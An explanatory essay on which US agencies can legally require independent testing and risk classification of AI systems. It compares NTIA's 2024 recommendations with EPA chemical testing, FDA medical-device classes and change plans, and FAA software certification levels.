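# US agencies' powers to require independent evaluation and risk categories for AI, and the gaps that need new law

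## How an agency gets the power to require a test

Federal agencies in the United States regulate by product and industry, and no single law decides whether an outside expert must test an AI system before people use it. The Food and Drug Administration oversees medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, and bank supervisors review the models banks use to lend and measure risk. Each agency has only the powers Congress has given it. Some can sort products into risk categories and demand evidence before anything goes on sale, while others can act only after a product causes harm or a company makes a false claim. An AI system built for one of these fields falls under that field's rules, but a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, belongs to no single field and may not be covered by any of these rules.

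*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) recommended that federal agencies "use existing and/or new authorities" to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems. Ellen P. Goodman was the principal author, and the report was published by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. An "authority" is a legal power granted by Congress, and an independent evaluation is testing or review by a government or private body other than the developer. For some systems, the report recommended evaluation both before and after release. It noted that some agencies can already establish risk categories and require independent evaluations, while others may need new powers. Whether an agency already has these powers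 depends on the wording of its statute.

The recommendation drew on more than 1,440 public comments, which NTIA received after publishing 34 questions in April 2023 about how to hold AI companies to account. An NTIA employee read every comment. Private individuals sent about 1,250 of them, and organizations or their representatives sent about 175. Roughly 48% of the organizational comments came from industry, 37% from advocacy groups, and 15% from universities and other research bodies.

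Commenters who wanted compulsory evaluation mostly argued that companies' incentives may lead them to assess themselves more leniently than an outsider would. One commenter expected market pressure, if it had any effect, to favor lax audits. Opponents pointed to the lack of agreed standards and to the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce put at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Engine, a startup advocacy group, warned that compulsory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around the large companies. OpenAI supported licenses for the most capable future models but said voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before deployment.

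Goodman favored compulsory audits for high-risk systems, but not for all of them at once. Auditing them all might not have been feasible in March 2024, because the AI auditing industry was still immature. The research group GovAI had told NTIA that only a few people and organizations knew how to audit the most advanced models. Goodman proposed delaying some requirements rather than dropping them, reasoning that a legal requirement for audits would make the supply of auditors grow faster. That is plausible, but it helps only an agency that has the power to require audits.

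The report was not binding, and it relied on work begun under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, so the recommendation lost the program it was meant to build on. The legal distinction behind the recommendation did not depend on who was president, because a president cannot give an agency a power over companies that Congress has withheld.

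### Statutes, rules, guidance and orders

Four kinds of document come up whenever an agency deals with a company, and they differ in who writes them and whom they bind.

A statute is a law passed by Congress. It creates the agency's power and also marks where the power stops. Statutes tend to be short on technical detail, so Congress often tells an agency to fill in the rest by rule. To make a rule, an agency usually publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone who cares to send them, and then publishes a final version with its reasons. From then on the rule binds every company it describes. Companies can challenge it in court, where judges check whether the agency had good enough reasons and whether the statute really allows the rule. (Courts have lately grown stricter about new readings of old statutes.)

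Guidance is quicker to produce but weaker, because it binds no one by itself. In it, an agency explains how it reads the law or what it hopes companies will do. A well-known AI example is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. A joint US and European text that Goodman quotes describes the framework as "not a compliance mechanism", and a developer can ignore it without breaking any law. Guidance has more influence when the agency can also refuse to approve a product, because a company that wants approval has a strong reason to follow it.

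An order applies only to the parties it names. The most familiar kind is an enforcement order, which requires a company that has broken a statute or rule to stop, fix the problem or pay. Congress sometimes also lets an agency use an order to create a new duty, such as running a particular test and handing over the results. Issuing this kind of order can be much faster than making a rule.

If Congress wanted hiring software checked for bias, it could pass a statute giving the Labor Department power over such software. The department would then write a rule setting the tests vendors must pass, issue guidance on how large a sample to use, and send an order to any vendor that skipped a test. Without the statute, the department could issue only the guidance.

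### Six questions about any power

Two agencies can both have "testing authority" and be able to do very different things with it. Six questions bring out the differences.

1. What product does the power cover? An agency with full control over aircraft has none over a chatbot, however dangerous the chatbot may be.
2. Who sets the risk category? Congress can write the categories into the statute, as it did with the classes of medical devices, or leave them to the agency. In some schemes the company makes the first call.
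3. Who does the testing? It may be government staff, a private laboratory or the developer. A power to require a test is not automatically a power to require an independent one, and under self-certification the maker simply declares that its product meets the rules.
4. Does the test come before or after release? Pre-market review, in which an agency examines a product before anyone may sell or use it, can prevent a first injury. A recall cannot.
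5. Who bears the burden of proof? When the evidence is thin, either the company fails to show that its product is safe or the agency fails to show that it is dangerous, and the statute determines which of these failures counts.
6. What happens if the agency does nothing? Agencies run out of staff, money and political support. In some schemes the product then goes on sale, and in others it waits.

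The last two tend to get too little attention. Both badly weakened the regulation of industrial chemicals, where Congress explicitly gave an agency the power to require tests but the agency could hardly use it.

### A testing power that rarely produced tests

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could find out which industrial chemicals were dangerous and restrict them. Judge Karen Henderson's federal appeals court opinion in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. EPA* describes the original terms (Henderson 2024). EPA could make a manufacturer test a chemical only if it found that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment, that the existing data were too poor to determine or predict the chemical's effects, and that testing was necessary to get better data.

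To make these findings, EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would produce such evidence, and it could require them only where evidence was scarce. The requirement was not completely circular, because "may present" is a lower bar than "presents". Congress also let EPA require tests without any prior suspicion of harm if companies made a chemical in substantial quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. But EPA needed data to show exposure too, and the companies often had those data.

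*Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2009), testimony to Congress by an official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how this worked in practice. EPA staff said the agency first issued a rule to collect exposure data or existing test results that companies would not volunteer, then a second rule to require new tests. A rule took 2 to 10 years to finish, and an earlier GAO review estimated that issuing one cost up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1988, as Henderson recounts, the same appeals court added to the burden by holding that judges must examine the evidence for these testing rules more closely than the evidence for most agency decisions.

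EPA required few tests under the statute. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979, and by 2006 it had required tests of fewer than 200 of them, according to Stephenson (2006), *Chemical Regulation*. EPA then tried harder, and from 2009 to early 2013 it required tests of 34 chemicals and announced plans for 23 more. But a rule took three to five years to finish, and companies needed another two to two and a half years to carry out the tests, according to a later GAO testimony also titled *Chemical Regulation*. The extra effort produced more tests, but they still covered only a small fraction of the chemicals in commerce.

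EPA also asked companies to volunteer basic data on chemicals made in high volumes, and many agreed. But Stephenson reported that in 2009 there were still more than 200 such chemicals for which no company had agreed to provide even the minimum data EPA thought it needed for an initial review. EPA officials said compulsory testing was the only practical way to be sure of getting the data for these chemicals, and requiring it meant going through the slow rulemaking process.

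The statute's wording was only part of the problem. EPA also had limited money, and a more aggressive agency might have pushed the "may present" standard further. But the contrast Stephenson drew with REACH, the European Union's 2006 chemicals law, is hard to explain by effort alone. REACH generally requires companies to supply data on health effects for chemicals made above certain volumes, while the American statute required EPA to show that it needed the data. An AI statute that put the same burden on the agency would run into the same difficulty, probably in a worse form, because a developer holds the model, the training records and the results of its own internal tests.

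New chemicals were subject to separate rules. A company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began production and submit any test data it already had, but it did not have to run new tests. Stephenson found that 85% of these notices contained no health or safety test data, in a system that took in about 700 new chemicals a year. Companies had little reason to test, because a test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a bad result would give EPA grounds to act. EPA mostly relied on computer models that compared a new chemical with known ones of similar structure. If EPA took no action within the 90 days, production could begin.

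### What Congress changed in 2016

In June 2016 Congress amended the statute through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The Act kept the original route, in which EPA must make certain findings before it can require tests, and added a second. Under the current U.S. Code, EPA may also require new data when it needs them to review a new chemical or to carry out a risk evaluation, a formal study of whether a chemical already on the market poses an unreasonable risk. EPA must show that it needs the information, but it does not have to show first that the chemical may be harmful. It may act by order, or by agreement with the company, instead of by rule.

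Congress attached conditions to EPA's power to require tests. EPA must publish a statement of need, describe how it used the information it could reasonably get, justify any test on vertebrate animals, and explain why it chose an order over a rule. It must normally require simple screening tests before elaborate ones. EPA can now also issue orders under its older testing authority, but only where it finds a possible unreasonable risk. Where it relies on large production and exposure, it must still write a rule. EPA's summary for companies, *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*, omits this distinction.

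EPA sets the testing protocols, but the manufacturers do the testing themselves or, with EPA's permission, name one manufacturer or a qualified third party to do it for them. Even the stronger version of the power therefore falls short of the independent evaluation that Goodman had in mind for AI.

The new orders were quicker than rules but not automatic. EPA (2022) described a batch of orders issued that March, covering eight chemicals, as only the third use of the new power in almost six years. One order told seven companies to test a solvent-like chemical, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, on earthworms and bobwhite quail. Their trade group challenged the quail test in court, and in July 2024 the judges set that requirement aside. EPA had said publicly that it knew of a 1979 study on chicken eggs and needed data on longer exposure. Henderson found that this one study was not enough to show how the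 available information had led EPA to require a new bird test. EPA had more material in its internal files, including spreadsheets of the studies it had considered, but it had not made this material public before the lawsuit, and the court refused to consider it.

That ruling left the power intact and sent the matter back to EPA for a better explanation. So an agency with a clear statutory right to order a test can lose more than two years over a single order if it does not explain its reasoning at the start. The same would presumably happen to an agency that ordered tests of an AI model and kept its grounds confidential, for security reasons, for example, unless Congress had provided for such confidentiality.

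For new chemicals the amendment reversed the effect of silence. EPA must now reach a decision before production starts, and the U.S. Code gives it three options:

- If EPA finds that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or ban it as far as necessary to protect against that risk.
- If the information is too thin to judge, or the chemical may present such a risk, or production and exposure will be substantial, EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical. The company may then go ahead only within the terms of the order.
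- If EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production may begin.

Insufficient evidence now leads to restrictions, whereas it used to favor the manufacturer. The review period is still 90 days, and EPA can extend it by up to another 90. If EPA misses the deadline, it refunds the company's fee and must still make a decision, but the company does not gain permission to produce.

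GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that from 2017 to 2022 EPA typically finished less than 10% of its pre-manufacture reviews on time, partly because it failed to recruit and develop enough staff. Many of those delays would have let untested chemicals onto the market under the 1976 wording, but the 2016 wording kept chemicals off the market, including harmless ones, at manufacturers' expense. In early 2026, committees in both chambers of Congress released drafts to revise the statute. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reported that the Senate draft would substantially change how EPA decides whether a company may make or import a new chemical, and would extend for 20 years the fees that help pay for the reviews.

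## Medical devices: risk classes and review before sale

Unlike the chemicals statute, which Congress passed the same year, the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 put the burden of proof on the maker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces them. Any new type of device, even a harmless one, starts in the highest risk class, Class III. It stays there "unless and until FDA takes an action" to move it, according to FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), and until then the maker cannot sell it without full approval.

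For medical devices, FDA already has much of what Goodman recommended for high-risk AI. But two limits matter a good deal for AI. The maker supplies the evidence, and these powers cover only products that meet the legal definition of a device.

### The three classes

A medical device's class depends on how much regulation FDA needs to be reasonably sure the device is safe and effective.

Class I is for low-risk products such as bandages, for which "general controls" are enough. These are duties that apply to every device. The company must register with FDA, list its products, follow rules on manufacturing quality, and report injuries and malfunctions. Most Class I products need no review before sale.

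Class II is for moderate-risk devices. General controls alone are not enough for them, but FDA knows enough about the type of product to write "special controls", such as a particular kind of test or a warning on the label. Most AI devices are in this class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Class III is for high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, and for new types of device that FDA has not yet placed in another class. These need premarket approval.

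A product's risk class depends on its technology and its intended use, meaning what its maker offers it for. Software that moves a worrying scan up a doctor's list can be in a lower class than software that makes the diagnosis, even if both use the same model.

### Three routes to market

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker picks a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and argues that its own product is "substantially equivalent". It must show that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness. It also submits test results showing that the new product performs as well as the predicate. FDA staff review the file and may ask for more information. If they agree, FDA issues an order that "clears" the device for sale.

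A maker with a new kind of product has no predicate. Before 1997, this left even a fairly safe invention stuck in Class III. Congress then created the De Novo route, in which the maker asks FDA to put a new type of device into Class I or II. At first the maker could ask only after FDA had rejected a 510(k) for the product, but Congress later let makers apply directly. FDA is supposed to decide within 120 days. If it agrees, it writes the special controls for the new type, and competitors can then use the product as a predicate, which spares them some of the work the first company did.

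The third route is premarket approval, for devices that remain in Class III. The maker has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, and cannot rely on comparison with an older product. For an AI device, that means developing clinical evidence, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

On every route to market, the company runs the tests or pays someone to run them, and FDA reviews the results. FDA does not normally run the model on patient scans that the company has never seen. When FDA lets an accredited outside reviewer examine a 510(k) first, that reviewer also works from the company's evidence. Independent review of a developer's own testing is weaker than independent testing but much stronger than self-certification, because FDA can refuse to authorize the device.

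### A stroke alert and the products that followed it

On September 29, 2017, Viz.ai asked FDA to classify ContaCT, software that looks for strokes. It receives a copy of a brain scan taken with dye in the blood vessels, traces the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. If that distance is below a fixed threshold, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. Meanwhile, a radiologist reads the scan as usual.

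That parallel arrangement made the product much easier to classify as moderate risk. If ContaCT misses a blocked artery, it sends no alert and the patient gets ordinary care. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a specialist's time. FDA's decision summary, republished by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, sets out this reasoning case by case.

Viz.ai's main evidence was a study of 300 stored scans, half of them with a blockage. FDA described the study as comparing the software with two trained neuroradiologists. The software flagged 87.8% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 89.6% of the scans without one (its specificity). In 44 correctly flagged cases, the software sent its alert after about 7 minutes on average, compared with about 59 minutes for a specialist to hear of the case under ordinary care.

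A test set in which half the scans show a blockage is a good way to measure those two rates, but it makes the alerts look more reliable than they will be in a hospital, where blockages are rarer. If 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a blockage, ContaCT would send about 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones at the rates in the study, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong. That may be acceptable for a tool that only asks a specialist to look sooner, but it would not be for one that made the diagnosis.

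FDA granted the request on February 13, 2018, and created a new Class II type, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software." Its special controls, as written, are fairly demanding. A company must describe its algorithm and its limits, fix its test methods in advance, and show that the device helps doctors triage. The test set must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different machines, to estimate performance separately for each. The label must report the test results with their statistical uncertainty and warn users of situations where the software may fail.

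Less than six months later, FDA cleared the first BriefCase product, from the Israeli company Aidoc, by comparing it with ContaCT. BriefCase looked for bleeding in the brain, while ContaCT looked for blocked arteries. BriefCase also read a different kind of scan and sent alerts to a radiologist's desktop instead of a specialist's phone. Aidoc argued that both products did the same job of flagging urgent scans without removing any scan from the queue, and FDA agreed. The clearance file reports a test on 198 cases.

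FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database now lists at least 65 clearances in this class from about 20 companies, including 18 for Aidoc. Viz.ai renamed ContaCT to Viz LVO and took it through its own 510(k) review in 2022.

In January 2026, the FDA cleared an Aidoc product that flags 11 problems in scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, from appendicitis to a broken pelvis (FDA, 2026). It runs on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains broadly and then adapts to particular tasks. Its predicate was another Aidoc product that was also adapted from a foundation model but flags only one problem, a tear in the wall of the aorta.

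| Product and date | What it flags | Predicate | Company's test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT, February 2018 | Blocked brain artery | None (De Novo) | 300 scans | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| BriefCase, August 2018 | Bleeding in the brain | ContaCT | 198 scans | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| BriefCase-Triage, July 2024 | Blood clots in the lungs | Its own earlier version | 499 scans | 94.4% | 94.4% |
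| BriefCase-Triage CARE, January 2026 | 11 findings in the body | Aidoc's aortic-tear product | 1,769 scans, 280 per finding | 94.0–99.3% | 95.7–99.3% |

The step from a torn aorta to appendicitis looks large, and it depends on how broadly one describes the intended use. Aidoc described that use as flagging urgent findings for earlier review, and pointed out that each of the 11 conditions is urgent in its own right. The new product took 45 seconds on average to send an alert, while the predicate took 10.7 seconds. Aidoc called the two times comparable because both products save minutes compared with ordinary care. In March 2026, FDA cleared four more findings, including a collapsed lung, with the same aortic-tear product as the predicate.

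Still, the comparison did not exempt Aidoc from testing. Aidoc tested each of the 11 findings separately against the judgment of three senior radiologists, using scans from six US sites that it had kept from the model's developers. This testing was careful, and the special controls that came with ContaCT require some testing of this kind. The summaries for the products in the table report accuracy and speed on stored scans, but none reports whether patients recovered better.

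### Updating a model without a new application

The lung-clot product shows a problem that AI creates for device law. Aidoc retrained the model on more data, added alternative sensitivity settings and reorganized the surrounding software. The product had the same purpose and was identical in most respects, but Aidoc filed a new 510(k) in June 2024. FDA cleared it four weeks later.

FDA's system rests on judging a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay much the same. Developers can improve a model every few weeks. In 2019 FDA proposed a way round this, the predetermined change control plan, and in December 2022 Congress wrote it into the statute. (The same act made companies plan for security flaws in devices that connect to the internet.)

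A company that wants to use a change plan submits it with its application for the device, and FDA reviews the two together. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes the company intends to make, its methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. If the company later makes one of those changes and the new version passes the tests in the plan, the company can release it without asking FDA again. Otherwise, the company needs a new submission, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains.

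Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists in X-rays. Under its plan, the company might retrain the software once a year on scans from new hospitals and release the new version only if it does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test scans. The company would then need no new application for each yearly update, but it would need one if it taught the software to find broken ankles.

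Congress set limits on these planned changes. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the original device must be safe and effective without any of them, so a company cannot rely on a promise to fix a weak product later. A device on the 510(k) route must also stay substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA may impose performance requirements for the changes and require notification if the device stops working as intended. Competitors may compare their products only with the version that FDA reviewed, not one changed under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small, unreviewed changes to one product could become the baseline for the next.

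The statute mentions devices on the 510(k) and premarket approval routes, and FDA's guidance also covers De Novo requests. Once FDA authorizes a plan, the company must follow it exactly or file again.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, only 43 of which (5.4%) had a change plan. The public documents for 72% of those plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers could not identify why so few companies use change plans. Companies may prefer an ordinary 510(k) because it can be quick for a modest update, as it was for Aidoc, while a change plan takes effort at the start and commits the company to methods it may later want to revise.

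Change plans also suit some kinds of AI better than others. A company that trains its own X-ray model knows roughly what changes it will make next year, but one that builds a medical product on another firm's general-purpose model may not know when or how that model will change. Unless it could freeze the version it used, it would probably struggle to write a plan that FDA could accept.

### How AI devices have fared after clearance

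FDA authorized its first AI device in 1995. Its public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries at the September 4, 2026 update, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list had 1,451 entries the year before.

Those totals do not show how well companies had tested the devices. The 510(k) route does not require a prospective study, in which researchers decide on the test first and then follow new patients. As a result, many AI devices reach the market with little or no clinical evaluation, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025).

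Researchers matched 950 AI devices on FDA's list with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They also sorted the devices by whether FDA's public summaries described no testing, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recall events. The most common cause, in 109 events, was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion that earlier research had found for 510(k) devices in general. Among all the AI devices, including those never recalled, about 97% got through their first year without a recall, and about 92% got through five years.

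Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Tinglong Dai, a senior member of the team, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

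This result calls for caution because it is a correlation, and the association with being a publicly traded company was stronger, at 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggested that investors may push such companies to launch quickly. But large companies probably have more customers to notice faults and larger departments to report them, so a recall can reflect diligence as well as a bad product. "No reported validation" means that FDA's public summary mentioned none, and a company may have run tests that the summary left out. The count of 182 is also higher than the number of separate faults, because a recall covering several devices was counted once for each device. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

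The early timing is harder to explain away, because a better test before launch might well have caught a measurement error that came to light within months. Lee and colleagues proposed either requiring prospective testing or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. The second option seems to suit AI well, since products could reach hospitals quickly and companies would still have to produce evidence from real use.

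It is unsettled whether FDA could do this under current law. In 2024, GAO recommended that FDA identify what changes to its powers it needed for AI devices and report them to Congress. In September 2025, FDA asked the public how best to measure the devices' real-world performance. Congress's funding law for fiscal year 2026 then gave FDA 90 days to report whether it needed new powers to monitor AI devices after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that others think current law is flexible enough. Some of that flexibility lets FDA reduce review, because it can exempt a type of Class II device from the 510(k). FDA had been considering this for several kinds of AI radiology software.

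### Software that the law leaves out

These rules apply only to devices, and in 2025 a federal court rejected FDA's attempt to regulate as devices the tests that laboratories develop for their own use. Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded software for hospital administration, for keeping patient records, for storing and displaying certain data, and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle in ways unrelated to treating or diagnosing disease.

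It also took out some clinical decision support, which is software that helps doctors and nurses decide what to do. To escape regulation, this software must meet four conditions, which the Congressional Research Service and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describe:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It works by displaying or analyzing medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
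- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

ContaCT analyzes scans, so it fails the first condition and needed FDA's permission, even though FDA itself called it decision support software. A program that checks a patient's chart, suggests a drug to the doctor and shows the relevant guideline could meet all four conditions. The last condition is hard to apply to modern AI. A large neural network can produce a fluent explanation of its advice, but the explanation may not reflect how it arrived at that advice, so it is debatable whether a doctor who reads it has reviewed the real basis.

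The developer makes the first judgment about whether its product is a medical device. If it decides that its software is not a device, it can start selling, and FDA finds out later, if at all. The law otherwise makes new devices wait for FDA, but on this question it works much more like self-certification.

On January 6, 2026, FDA revised its guidance documents on decision support and wellness products. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither document mentions AI. The paper also calls it unusual for FDA to make changes of this size without asking for public comment.

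Lawyers disagree about how much changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products go on sale without review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) identifies useful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation, because FDA kept many of its existing policies. These views are compatible because FDA cannot rewrite the four conditions set by Congress but can read them more generously. A later commissioner could reverse that reading about as quickly as FDA adopted it.

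FDA's new guidance on wellness products replaces a 2019 version and keeps the agency's policy of not regulating low-risk ones, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that a wearable or app can still come under FDA regulation if its labeling refers to a disease or its functions suggest clinical decisions. FDA probably wouldn't regulate an app that coaches people to sleep longer, but it probably would if the same app were sold as a test for sleep apnea.

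### Chatbots and generative AI

A general chatbot that answers health questions fits none of these categories neatly. The exclusion for decision support covers only recommendations to professionals, so it does not apply when the chatbot advises patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. But that definition depends on intended use. A developer that offers its chatbot as an all-purpose assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice has a strong argument that it never intended a medical use, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

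The law puts a heavier burden on a company that makes a narrower and more honest claim about what its product is for. A small company that adapts a general-purpose model to advise patients after surgery, and advertises it for that use, has probably made a device and needs FDA's permission to sell it. The developer of the underlying model can let its model answer the same patients' questions without that permission.

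FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Aidoc's foundation model does not count because it flags scans rather than writing text or creating images. The closest so far is RecovryAI's app for patients, which FDA gave "breakthrough" status in March 2026. That status lets the company work faster and more closely with FDA's reviewers, but it does not permit sale. FDA has also discussed generative AI at two meetings of its outside advisory committee on digital health.

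The 510(k) route needs a predicate, and no generative device exists to serve as one, so the first applicant will probably have to go through De Novo or premarket approval. FDA will then have to decide what a good test looks like. The controls it wrote for ContaCT assume a narrow input and a yes-or-no answer, which a company can score against a radiologist's reading. A chatbot takes any question and can go wrong in ways nobody listed beforehand, for example by inventing a drug interaction or reassuring someone who needs an ambulance. A company could still have doctors grade a sample of the chatbot's answers, but the results would depend heavily on which questions the company chose.

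For these reasons, the Congressional Research Service reports, some people want an entirely different framework, perhaps one that treats generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. It could work more like licensing, with supervised practice at first and more freedom later. Utah has partly moved in this direction with pilots in 2026 that let AI renew or issue prescriptions. States license doctors and pharmacists and decide who may prescribe, so Utah can change its own rules to let software do so. But it cannot change the federal definition of a device, so a company with Utah's permission may still need the FDA's.

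## Aviation: certification scaled to the severity of failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its evidence requirements for a part on what would happen to the aircraft if the part failed. The worse the outcome, the more evidence the manufacturer must produce, whether the part is a seat-back screen or the software that moves the tail. FDA's treatment of a medical device, by contrast, depends largely on the use for which its maker markets it.

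The FAA's main power is over the type certificate, its approval of an aircraft design. Federal law directs the agency to issue one when it finds that the design meets its safety standards, and the applicant must show that it does. The aircraft cannot enter airline service if the evidence is insufficient or the FAA has not finished its review. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes a process of up to eight phases. The process also covers later changes. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that a manufacturer that wants to add AI to a certified aircraft must go through certification again.

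### From a failure to a software level

A manufacturer first lists how each aircraft function could fail and how each failure would affect the airplane, crew and passengers. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular for airliners, sorts these failures into five categories. The binding rule describes how likely a failure may be in terms such as "extremely improbable", and the circular gives numbers for these terms. Each number is an average over all the hours that all airplanes of the type will fly.

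The category also determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software involved. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 document from the standards bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. It has five levels, each with its own set of objectives. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and the code-testing requirements come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

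| Category | Worst effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | How much of the code tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set amount |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
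| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition within each decision |

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the airplane is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. At level C, at least one test must run the line that sounds the alarm. At level B, the tests must produce both outcomes, alarm and no alarm. At level A, they must also show that changing only the height can turn the alarm on or off, and that changing only the gear position can too.

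Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but its objectives are harder to meet. By Rapita's count, someone other than the author must check the work for 33 objectives at level A and 8 at level C. That person can work for the same company, so this is a weaker kind of independence than Goodman recommended for AI.

The levels exist because nobody can measure the reliability of complex software directly. Engineers can estimate how fast a pump wears out, but software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, and a modern system has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", a planned series of steps for finding and correcting such mistakes, and expects more rigor where the consequences of failure are worse.

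Designers must also assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure, and show that the result would not be catastrophic.

### A neural network that finds the runway

The Swiss company Daedalean and the FAA spent a year applying this method to a landing aid built on neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from numerical weights that developers set by training on examples. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail. The system takes pictures of the ground ahead, and its networks locate the runway in each one. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

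In March 2021 the team flew 18 approaches in Florida in a small Cessna, with FAA researchers present. On the first flight, the system temporarily lost its guidance on two approaches. On the second, an error in its runway database made its guidance slightly inaccurate. The team had not yet built the monitor meant to warn of such problems.

Balduzzi and colleagues then rated the same system for two different uses.

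In the advisory use, a pilot lands by eye in daylight and good visibility, with the system as an aid. If the system fails to find the runway, the pilot has slightly more work, so the failure is minor. Plausible but wrong guidance is more serious, though the pilot should notice the mismatch and correct the approach. The team rated that failure as major, so the guidance function needs level C.

In the other use, the system lands the aircraft by itself, so the same wrong guidance could fly it into the ground. Because that failure is catastrophic, the guidance function needs level A, even though the network and its error rate may be the same in both uses.

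For airliners, the allowed probability falls from 1 in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure to 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one. The FAA accepts more risk in small aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flying 500 hours a year each could have about five major failures a year but only one catastrophic failure in 2,000 years. Flight tests could conceivably demonstrate the rate for major failures, since 95% confidence would require about 300,000 hours without one, or roughly seven months of flying by the whole fleet. Demonstrating the rate for catastrophic failures would require 3 billion hours, or 6,000 years.

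A manufacturer could rely less on the network by adding an independent monitor that compares the network's guidance with data from other sensors. A second copy of the network would not help much, because the same unusual picture would probably produce the same error in both copies, and the FAA treats failures with a common cause as a single failure.

### Why learned software fits the method badly

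DO-178C relies on traceability. An engineer should be able to trace a requirement for the whole aircraft through more detailed requirements to particular lines of code, and back. If a line of code serves no requirement, or a requirement has no code, someone has made a mistake. Trained networks can't be traced this way. A developer can require a network to find runways in haze, but no particular weight or group of weights implements that requirement. According to the FAA, the designer can neither derive the low-level requirements nor check them against the higher ones, because the trained network takes their place.

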